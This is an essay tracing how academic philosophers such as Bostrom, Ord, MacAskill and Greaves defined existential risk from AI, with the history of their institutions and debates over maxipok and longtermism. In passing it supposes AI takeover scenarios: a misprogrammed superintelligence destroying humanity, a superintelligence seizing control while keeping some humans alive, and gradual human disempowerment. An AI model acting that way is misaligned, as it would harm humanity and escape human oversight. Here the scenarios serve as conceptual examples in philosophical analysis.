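# How academic philosophers framed the existential risk from AI

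## The philosophers, their institutions and the circles around them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an essay Samuel Butler wrote in 1863. The idea's present form owes much to a few academic philosophers who, from the late 1990s on, supplied definitions, arguments with numbered premises, and a moral case for urgency. The best known are Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Most of them worked at Oxford, and most also belonged to communities outside the university that had taken up the subject for their own reasons.

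Framing a problem means choosing the categories, questions and standards of importance that people use to approach it. Suppose a company is about to build a very capable AI system. One observer asks how we can control a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. This observer treats the machine as the main actor and humanity as a single "we", and would consult mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers. Another observer asks who should own and govern AI. This observer sees firms, states, workers and voters as the main actors, and who counts as "we" is in dispute. Even a perfectly obedient machine could then be a disaster if the wrong people give it orders. Someone can care about both questions, but a community that spends twenty years on one of them will end up with concepts, experts and paid posts suited to that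 question.

Beard and Torres similarly sort research on existential risk into paradigms, a term they borrow from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, for a shared set of concepts and practices. They tell paradigms apart by how researchers define their key terms, what values motivate them, how they classify risks and which methods they use. On their account, the first paradigm, which they date from 2002, rested on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Effective altruists, who try to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good, then built another on its foundations. These four criteria are useful, though the labels are not quite neutral. The journalist Tom Ough, whose chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) is the fullest outside account of the Oxford group, describes Torres as a former longtermist turned critic (longtermists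 think that making the far future go better is one of the most important moral tasks we have today).

### The philosophers

Bostrom, a Swede born in 1973, studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, then philosophy and physics at Stockholm. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000, two years as a lecturer at Yale, and a postdoctoral fellowship that took him to Oxford in 2003. His early specialty was observation selection effects, the distortions that arise because evidence can only be collected where observers exist. He was also already publishing on the themes that later made him famous. "How Long Before Superintelligence?" appeared in 1998, a paper on existential risks in 2002, and "Astronomical Waste", about the value at stake in a very long future, in 2003. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute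 (FHI) at Oxford, which he directed throughout its existence.

Two older philosophers had laid some of the groundwork. John Leslie, of the University of Guelph in Canada, published *The End of the World* in 1996, a study of human extinction and the "doomsday argument", which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity may not last long. Derek Parfit, of All Souls College, Oxford, worked on personal identity and on what people owe to future generations. According to Ough, Bostrom lodged in Parfit's house during FHI's first years and collected the rent from the other lodgers.

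Chalmers came from a different part of philosophy and has worked mostly in Arizona, Canberra and New York, where he teaches at New York University. He became known in the 1990s for the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why physical processes in a brain come with any experience at all. In 2010 he turned to the "singularity", by which he mainly meant an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine capability as each generation of systems designs a better one. He has since returned to AI through the topic of consciousness, co-writing the 2024 paper *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*.

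Ord trained as a computer scientist before he took up philosophy, and he was one of Bostrom's early recruits to FHI. In 2006, before AI became the institute's main focus, the two published an article in the journal *Ethics* on how a bias towards the status quo affects debates about human enhancement. Ord has also worked on the cost-effectiveness of health programmes, the ethics of uncertainty and the probability of human extinction.

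MacAskill, who went by William Crouch until his marriage in 2013, was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024. Much of his academic work concerns moral uncertainty, or how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right, and he later became the most visible advocate of longtermism. Hilary Greaves, his frequent co-author, who wrote "The Case for Strong Longtermism" with him, is less well known to the public. She started in the philosophy of physics and, according to Beard and Torres, moved to moral philosophy to have more effect on the world. She was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford centre where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, credits her with creating a community of academics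 around the subject.

### Transhumanists and rationalists

In the 1990s, before he had a post at Oxford, Bostrom joined the Extropians, an email list that had been running since 1991. The name plays on "entropy", the tendency towards decay. Extropians thought that living beings ought to be able to defy decay and stay vital indefinitely. Their interests included life extension, freezing bodies for later revival, nanotechnology, machine intelligence and digital money. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist whom Bostrom later hired at FHI, joined in the same decade, and the engineer Eric Drexler, the leading popularizer of nanotechnology, was also an Extropian. In 1998, while still a doctoral student, Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which gave the wider transhumanist movement a formal organization.

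Another Extropian was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who had left high school to teach himself and who often corresponded with Bostrom. In 2000 Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to the institute's own history, Yudkowsky came to see between 2000 and 2003 that making such a system's goals fit human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. The field now calls it alignment, a term that came into use more than a decade later. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

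Beard and Torres date the founding of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, to 2005, the year Bostrom opened FHI at Oxford. MIRI, the better authority on its own founding, dates it to 2000. So a small organization with no university behind it had been working on the goals of superintelligent machines for at least two years before FHI opened.

*Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on human error and how to reason better, went online in November 2006. Accounts differ over whom to credit. Sandberg's official retrospective, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), counts the blog as part of FHI's outreach. Beard and Torres name Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as the founders, and MIRI traces the forum LessWrong to the posts Yudkowsky wrote in these years. The accounts are compatible, since Hanson was an FHI research associate and Yudkowsky was one of the blog's main writers. Hanson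 eventually kept *Overcoming Bias* as a personal blog, while Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI became the core reading of LessWrong. The people who gathered there, who call themselves rationalists, had come to read about clear thinking, and many of them became worried about AI.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism first focused on global poverty. Ord had read the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's argument that if you would ruin a coat to pull a drowning child out of a pond, you should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord accepted this conclusion, though most readers find a way to reject it. The most cost-effective charities he could find treated neglected diseases in poor countries, and he pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance.

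Ord's research supplied the movement's central empirical claim, that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude. He argued that a donor or government that fails to compare them can easily lose 99% of the good its money could have done. For anyone who accepts this, choosing between causes matters far more than giving a little extra to a cause they already support.

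In 2009 Ord met MacAskill, then a graduate student, for coffee in a graveyard, and they talked for five hours. That year they launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. MacAskill went on to co-found 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He dates them to 2011 and 2012 respectively. None of these projects was originally about AI. The habit of comparing causes later led many effective altruists to shift their focus from malaria to the far future, where they concluded most of the people they might help would live.

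### Where the circles overlapped

Bostrom is the clearest example of someone who belonged to several circles at once. He was an Extropian, a founder of organized transhumanism, an Oxford professor, and the director of FHI, the institute behind the blog that LessWrong grew out of. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and he and Bostrom wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge University Press handbook. Ough sees that chapter as the point where Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia.

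Ord, a senior researcher at FHI and a founder of effective altruism, linked the two in much the same way. By 2014 Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill were all named on an FHI report on unprecedented technological risks. Sandberg says that effective altruists took the idea of existential risk from FHI, and that FHI learned from them to choose research topics by asking how much difference its own work would make. From 2021 FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism had offices in the same building.

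These overlapping circles were not a single movement. Ord and MacAskill came to the subject through Singer and a concern with poverty, and Beard and Torres themselves say that effective altruism had no prior commitment to transhumanism. Greaves came from physics. Chalmers was less closely tied to the group than the others, but he wrote his 2010 paper after being invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized. Shared membership made it easy for ideas to spread, but it doesn't show who had them first.

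### From founding to closure

The main dates on the academic side are these:

- **2005:** Bostrom founds FHI.
- **2010:** Chalmers publishes "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. He had begun a book on existential risk in general in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew it.
- **2020:** Ord publishes *The Precipice*, a survey of existential risks for general readers, in the weeks before Britain's first pandemic lockdown.
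- **2022:** MacAskill publishes *What We Owe the Future*, the popular case for longtermism.
- **16 April 2024:** Oxford closes FHI.

In its early years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and it made AI a primary topic only around 2011. It added a programme on AI governance in 2017, a dozen years after it opened, because its researchers had come to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough if nobody had worked out how to put it into practice.

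People still dispute why Oxford closed FHI. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, warns that his account is not unbiased. Ough found former colleagues who partly blamed FHI itself. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In Ough's magazine version of the story, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom said he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

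In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish a message Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996. In it he had written that Black people are "more stupid" than white people and that he thought this was true. Bostrom published the message himself, with an apology repudiating it. Oxford suspended and investigated him, then told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university said the message had nothing to do with closing the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

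The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough's book, published the same year, still describes GPI as the institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI's own *History of GPI* gives no reason for the closure. It dates the institute's founding to 2018, while MacAskill dates it to 2017.

Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded in 2024. MacAskill is a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no tie to the university, where he studies how societies should prepare for very capable AI. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists articles by him into April 2026. Ough wrote in 2025 that Ord was also at Forethought. Sandberg has joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm.

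## Existential risk as a category

*Existential Risks* (2002), which Bostrom published while at Yale, gave the field its name. In it he sorted dangers by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each person would fare. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and otherwise "terminal". His endurable examples were a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). His terminal examples were a fatal car crash (personal) and a genocide (local). He marked the global, terminal category with an X for existential risk, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

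Bostrom's category was new in grouping dangers by their outcome, although an asteroid, a virus and a war have little in common as causes and different experts study them. He had a practical reason for this. People learned to manage epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, which cannot work against a disaster that allows no second try. Leslie's 1996 book on human extinction had partly taken this approach, but most earlier thinking about the end of humanity concerned nuclear weapons. As Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020), philosophers discussed the subject as "nuclear ethics", and the discussion faded after the Cold War.

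Bostrom's definition was also new in including the loss of humanity's potential. For an individual, he counted a life sentence in prison as a terminal outcome, even though the victim stays alive. Humanity could likewise survive but lose its chance of anything better. The loss must be permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

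### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. One class, which he called bangs, covers fairly sudden extinctions, whether accidental or deliberate. His AI example is a superintelligence whose makers mistakenly give it the wrong goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

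In a crunch, human life goes on but humanity never becomes "posthuman", Bostrom's word for a stage well beyond present human limits. He gave no AI example, and most of the causes he listed involve too little technology: exhausted resources, a world government that halts progress, or technical difficulties that nobody overcomes.

Bostrom defines a shriek as a posthuman future that contains only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. He describes two ways AI could cause one. A badly programmed superintelligence might take over and carry out its faulty goals, or a small group might control the first superintelligence and choose its goals, so that the future reflects the peculiar values of the AI's owners. His classification therefore covered who owns AI from the start, though he gave the question one paragraph, under repressive regimes.

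A whimper is a slow decline that sets in after a posthuman civilization has arisen. Bostrom sketched how AI might lead to one. Machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve very fast. Those that spent resources on anything unproductive, whom he called "hobbyists", would lose ground to those that didn't. Much of what we value, such as play, might be a hobby, and the winners might not even be conscious. Taxing the non-hobbyists could help, but only if no rival society refused to do the same. He concluded that the only protection might be a "singleton", a single independent decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

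### Maxipok

Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from the category, which he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where any outcome without an existential disaster is okay. He meant it as an aid to setting priorities and accepted that people have other moral aims. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since nobody can rule out extinction, every action has roughly the same worst case, so under maximin we should do whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near or, in Bostrom's words, "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he limited maxipok to cases where we act out of impersonal concern for humankind, and based its urgency on the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

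Maxipok grades futures as pass or fail. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that this can lead people badly astray. They split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and V the average value of the futures that avoid it, with catastrophe counted as zero. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for acting. Then:

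gain from acting = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain or loss from changing how good the surviving futures are. In their example, governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, which would make civilization 5% worse for the rest of time. If V₀ is 100, the first term is +1 and the second is −5, for a net loss of 4, but under maxipok the governments should still form the world government.

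Bostrom had conceded that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi examine three possible reasons to expect such a split. First, decent societies might drift towards the best kind of society. Second, goodness might have a ceiling that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. Finally, the best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that all other uses count for almost nothing. They reject the first two reasons and are agnostic about the third. They add that rival groups might divide up outer space. If some groups used their share well and others badly, the future could have any value between the extremes.

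One commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* replied that most lasting changes of this kend would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. Maxipok would then still hold in many cases. The reply doesn't apply to the world government, which reduces the value of the future by only 5%, and the commenter conceded that a universe split evenly between a good civilization and a bad one is also an exception.

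### From potential to expected value and back

Bostrom's 2013 definition is close to the first. It counts a risk as existential if it threatens intelligent life from Earth with premature extinction, or with a permanent and severe loss of its chances of developing well. Bostrom included "premature" because even a successful civilization will end some day. He also replaced the four earlier classes with new ones based on "technological maturity", a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. Humanity can go extinct before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it ("permanent stagnation"), reach it in a way that is dismal and beyond repair ("flawed realization"), or reach it with good prospects and later lose them permanently ("subsequent ruination").

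In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) found a gap in defining existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of potential. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If this doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out exactly the sort of event we should be trying to prevent. But if it does count and humanity then escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. They thought the trouble was that potential comes in degrees. They proposed to count as an existential catastrophe anything that wipes out "a large fraction of expected value", meaning the total value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. On this account the takeover is one catastrophe, and the later loss of any hope of escape is another. An escape would be the opposite, an "existential eucatastrophe",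 which borrows Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord returned to the idea of potential, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divided such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He was deliberately vague about how complete the destruction must be. Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes him as saying it may be "nearly complete", with "some remote chance of recovery".

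In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) argues that humanity's potential, once made precise, comes down to the ordinary expected value of the future. She reaches this conclusion by ruling out two alternatives. Potential can't be the value of the best future still possible, because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in theory reassemble humanity. It also can't be the value we would expect if humanity acted as well as it could, since a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely because people won't act that well.

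That leaves the question of whose probabilities to use. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent. When the public finds out, its estimate of the future's value falls sharply, but the discovery only reveals a catastrophe that has already happened. She prefers to judge an event only by what it would cause, not by what it would reveal.

### Global catastrophes and astronomical suffering

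Global catastrophic risk is a broader and looser term than existential risk. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used it for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of catastrophes, and treats existential risk as a subset. But existential risks don't all fit within that subset, because a permanent halt to progress could be existential without killing anyone or disrupting anything. Convergence Analysis complains that in practice people use the two terms interchangeably, or say "existential" when they mean extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise writers to use "extinction risk" when that is what they mean.

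S-risks, or suffering risks, are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, perhaps far more than in all of human history. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes them as a special kind of existential risk, but they fit the definitions awkwardly. Bostrom's 2013 scale of severity stops at "crushing", which includes death, though a footnote mentions that one could add a "hellish" level for states much worse than death. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of constantly tormented people this century and then dies, after which life returns to normal. This could lose as much expected value as extinction, but it isn't an existential catastrophe if the definition requires a permanent loss.

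Concern about s-risks can even lead to the opposite conclusion from maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if the value of good outcomes has a low upper limit and the badness of suffering has no limit, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if the chance of the very worst future exceeded about one in ten billion trillion. Someone who held that view of value might therefore prefer extinction.

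### Four test cases

The definitions agree about an asteroid that kills everyone. They come apart over less obvious cases:

- A dictatorship rules the world for some centuries, then falls, and humanity recovers.
- Humanity settles permanently at a comfortable level not far above today's.
- AI successors peacefully replace human beings.
- People hand over decisions to AI systems bit by bit until they have little influence left.

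The philosophers ruled on some of these themselves; the other verdicts follow from their wording.

| Definition | Dictatorship that falls | Comfortable plateau | AI successors | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2002 | No | Yes (a crunch) | Only if little of what we value survives | Only if irrevocable and most value goes |
| Bostrom 2013 | No | Yes (stagnation) | Only if the result is dismal | Only if permanent and the result is dismal |
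| Cotton-Barratt and Ord 2015 | Yes, if escape looked unlikely | Only if we had expected much better | Only if expected value falls sharply | Perhaps, but no single event may qualify |
| Ord 2020 | Yes, if recovery was only a remote chance | Yes, if our potential is far greater | Only if the successors are worth much less | Only if it destroys our potential |

Philosophers disagree about whether to judge the dictatorship by what happened or by the prospects at the time. For Bostrom, it was not an existential catastrophe because the regime eventually fell, and in 2013 he called a delay of even several million years "brief". Cotton-Barratt and Ord look at the odds on the day of the takeover. If the chance of escape was 30% and life under the regime is worth almost nothing, the takeover destroyed about 70% of expected value. That is an existential catastrophe if a "large fraction" means half,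 but not if it means 90%, and Greaves thinks either threshold is reasonable. Under Ord's 2020 wording, the takeover probably wouldn't count, because a 30% chance of escape is hardly "remote".

In 2002 Bostrom noted that if a desirable future must include many of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity that took eighty years would be a major existential risk, unless medicine or freezing kept those people from dying. A dictatorship lasting centuries would then also be an existential risk. He left open whether a desirable future must include them.

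A future in which people live comfortably but humanity never advances further is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definitions, however happy the people are, because he compares their world with the best that humanity could have reached. Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare it with what we had reason to expect, so little is lost if such a plateau was always the most likely future. In 2020, Ord argued that locking in the present state of civilization would be a catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, even though the child may not suffer immediately.

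None of the four definitions makes the survival of *Homo sapiens* decisive. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because he saw no reason to think a biological species marks the limits of what we value. His example of a bad replacement is machines that aren't conscious, which would leave a rich and capable world with arguably nobody in it to benefit. Ord describes a similar case, in which people willingly replace themselves with machines that can't feel. Greaves adds that even unfeeling machines needn't be a catastrophe if they went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes the more literal view that human extinction has happened once every member of *Homo sapiens* is gone. MacAskill and Assadi describe the reverse case, an existential catastrophe without extinction, in which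 a superintelligence takes over and makes the future nearly worthless but keeps some humans alive, as we have done with giant pandas.

A slow loss of influence, which some writers would call an accumulative risk, is the hardest case for the 2015 definition, because the definition requires an event and each step in the handover may do almost no harm. One of the versions Greaves considers avoids this problem by comparing prospects at two dates. But the larger disagreement is about whether influence matters in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human disempowerment as an existential outcome in its own right if there is no realistic way to reverse it, even if people stay alive and prosperous. Bostrom and Ord judge outcomes by how good the future is, so their definitions do not seem to count permanent rule by machines as a catastrophe if the machines rule well.

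### The ideal inside the definition

Critics object that "potential" and "technological maturity" assume a contested picture of what humanity is for. Their strongest example is the plateau, since a contented people who decided to stay human, on one planet, with roughly today's technology, would by definition have suffered an existential disaster. Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that a failure to develop technological civilization would count as a disaster because of how he had defined the term. In 2013 he described stagnation as a purely descriptive category, unlike flawed realization, which requires a value judgment. Deciding whether humanity has stagnated requires no value judgment, but listing stagnation among catastrophes does, and Bostrom's reason for listing it is his view that mature technology could create astronomical numbers of long and happy lives. Ord's analogy with an uneducated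 child has the same weakness, because nobody knows what a grown-up species would look like, whereas we do know what a grown-up human being needs.

The usual reply is that extinction is bad on nearly every moral view. Bostrom gives several reasons that don't depend on adding up happiness. Extinction would frustrate most people's strongest preferences, end what the philosopher Robert Adams called the project of the human future, and squander what earlier generations handed down. And if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everybody is presumably wrong too.

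Greaves lists several views on which human extinction might not be so bad. Some philosophers doubt that failing to create future people harms anyone, some give strong priority to preventing suffering, and some think other animals would be better off without us. A reviewer of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books notes that Ord, when younger, took comfort in the thought that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, and finds his case for caring about the long-term future incomplete. Greaves adds that even people who are untroubled by extinction are likely to want a term for outcomes such as a permanent totalitarian takeover.

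The reply works for extinction and the worst dystopias, but not for a permanent plateau. People can also agree that extinction is bad without agreeing that preventing it outranks everything else. Bostrom's better defence of the wider category is that we may be confused about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open until we are wiser, and a permanent plateau would close them. I find this more persuasive, but it isn't neutral either, since the position he wants us to reach includes far greater technological power.

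### AI on one scale with nuclear war

The category gave people a reason to discuss AI alongside dangers that governments already took seriously. Bostrom ordered his list of bangs roughly from most to least probable in his estimation, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and engineered pathogens fifth.

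Bostrom's category of existential risk can include speculative dangers because he defined risk by what we know at the time. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk because nobody could be sure then. By this standard, a danger can qualify even if nobody has seen it happen. A war between India and Pakistan could kill millions, but it falls outside the category because humanity would recover. In 2013 Bostrom warned that new research money might go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines found easy to study, at the expense of more important ones such as machine superintelligence.

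In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, used the same grouping in a public statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom, Chalmers, Ord and MacAskill were among those who signed, according to a forum review of the book *More Everything Forever*.

A common scale also lets people trade one risk against another, and in 2002 Bostrom used it to argue for building superintelligence sooner. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once we had it, it could help protect us from other risks, especially those from nanotechnology.

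## The value of the long future and longtermism

Bostrom's category separates a disaster that ends humanity from one that kills millions but leaves the rest to recover. How much worse the first is depends on how much weight we give to the people who would have lived later. Moral philosophers had views on that question long before anyone connected it with AI.

### Sidgwick and Parfit on extinction

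The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, who judged acts by the total happiness they produce. In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Sidgwick (1907) asked whether an act can be right for one person even though it would be a disaster if everyone did it. One of his examples was celibacy. A few celibates do no harm, because plenty of other people want families, but a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" for a utilitarian, at least for one who ranks human happiness above that of other animals. Sidgwick made the point only in passing, but his example isolates the value of future lives. Nobody dies early in a universal refusal, so most of what is bad about it must lie in the happy lives that never begin.

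Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone is "very much greater". Civilization is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If we compare that whole possible history to a day, everything so far has taken a fraction of a second. The descendants of those who survived the 99% war could still live through the rest of that history.

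Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others think the mere sum of happiness has little value and care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would also object to extinction, because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes another reason to object, that humanity is a valuable thing that already exists and so is worth conserving. Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, the difference being that others will outlive them, so deaths alone can't explain why extinction seems so terrible.

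These reasons support different conclusions. Someone who wants to conserve humanity has good reason to prevent extinction but no particular wish for trillions of extra people. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, say the most common argument for making the prevention of extinction a global priority is that extinction would prevent a great many happy lives. The theory behind that argument is also the least settled. If we add up happiness, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can count as better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory, which he called Theory X, that would avoid this conclusion and solve several related problems, but he admitted that he hadn't found it.

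### A percentage point against ten million years

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, if its stars were settled. It has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at a time, or 10²³ each century if a life lasts about a hundred years. The "waste" of the title is the loss of possible lives through delay, some 30 trillion for every second the stars remain unsettled.

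This looks like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years, which is ten million centuries:

- The whole future holds 10⁷ × 10²³ = 10³⁰ lives.
- One percentage point less existential risk is worth 0.01 × 10³⁰ = 10²⁸ lives.
- A delay of ten million years (10⁵ centuries) costs 10⁵ × 10²³ = 10²⁸ lives.

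So cutting the risk by one percentage point makes up for a delay of ten million years even if survival is otherwise almost certain. If survival is less likely, it makes up for a longer delay, because a delay matters less when we might never reach the stars anyway. With even odds of survival, the break-even delay is nearly twenty million years. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

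The number of stars cancels out of this comparison because both sides count future people. It matters only when we weigh future people against present ones. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many later writers use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction. It suggests calling that loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay.

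By 2013 Bostrom had a much larger number. He estimated that a mature civilization running minds on computers could produce at least 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life. Even with a 1% chance that this is right, he wrote, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives. But his own figures give:

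0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² years of life

or about 10³⁰ lives of a hundred years each. The printed result is too small by a factor of ten billion. The slip works against Bostrom, and correcting it changes none of his recommendations. That is a reason for unease in itself, since a calculation that can be wrong by ten billion without affecting the advice isn't doing much to guide it.

The arithmetic in Bostrom's more modest calculation is correct as printed. If people never leave Earth, he counts at least 10¹⁶ future lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁸ of them, or a hundred times a million. David Thorstad, a philosopher who once worked at GPI, quotes this passage in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* as an example of how estimates of this kind inflate the value of reducing risk. He accepts the multiplication but objects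 to how long Bostrom assumes humanity will last.

### The word and the argument

Accounts differ on who coined the word "longtermism". Beard and Torres say the philosopher Nick Beckstead used it for his position in his doctoral thesis. The Conversation's *Longtermism* credits MacAskill with coining it in 2017. A forum post, *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet*, credits MacAskill and Ord together.

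The primary texts suggest that MacAskill named longtermism, a view Beckstead had already systematized. Beckstead's thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argues that the path our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years matters most in expectation. MacAskill has cited this as a statement close to strong longtermism, but says that the cluster of views had no name until recently. Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had started discussions about what to call it, and MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017.

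In 2017 MacAskill used "longtermism" to mean the view that effects on the very long run are the most important determinant of the value of what we do today. He later softened this to "a key moral priority of our time", partly because he expected the public to accept that the long-term future is one important priority but to resist the claim that it is the most important. He compared longtermism to environmentalism, which doesn't require anyone to put the environment above everything else.

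The older, bolder claim became "strong longtermism", which Greaves and MacAskill defend in "The Case for Strong Longtermism". They argue, roughly, that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are close to best for the far future and do most of their good there. They make separate claims about which options are best and what we ought to do, since someone could accept the first and still think that people have special duties to their children or neighbours.

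The basic argument is short:

1. People who will live in the future count morally, just as people alive now do.
2. There could be a very large number of them.
3. We can affect whether they live and how well their lives go.
4. So improving their prospects is a key moral priority.

Strong longtermism also requires that the expected benefit to the far future exceed anything the same effort could do for people now. And it requires us to be willing to act on expected value even when nearly all of that value comes from an unlikely outcome.

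### People who might never exist

Many philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived in the year 3000 never exist, so on this view they lose nothing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) lists this view among the ways to deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, citing Jan Narveson, who defended such a view in the 1970s. The view challenges the first premise on one reading, since we can agree that future people count once they exist without agreeing that we have a reason to create them.

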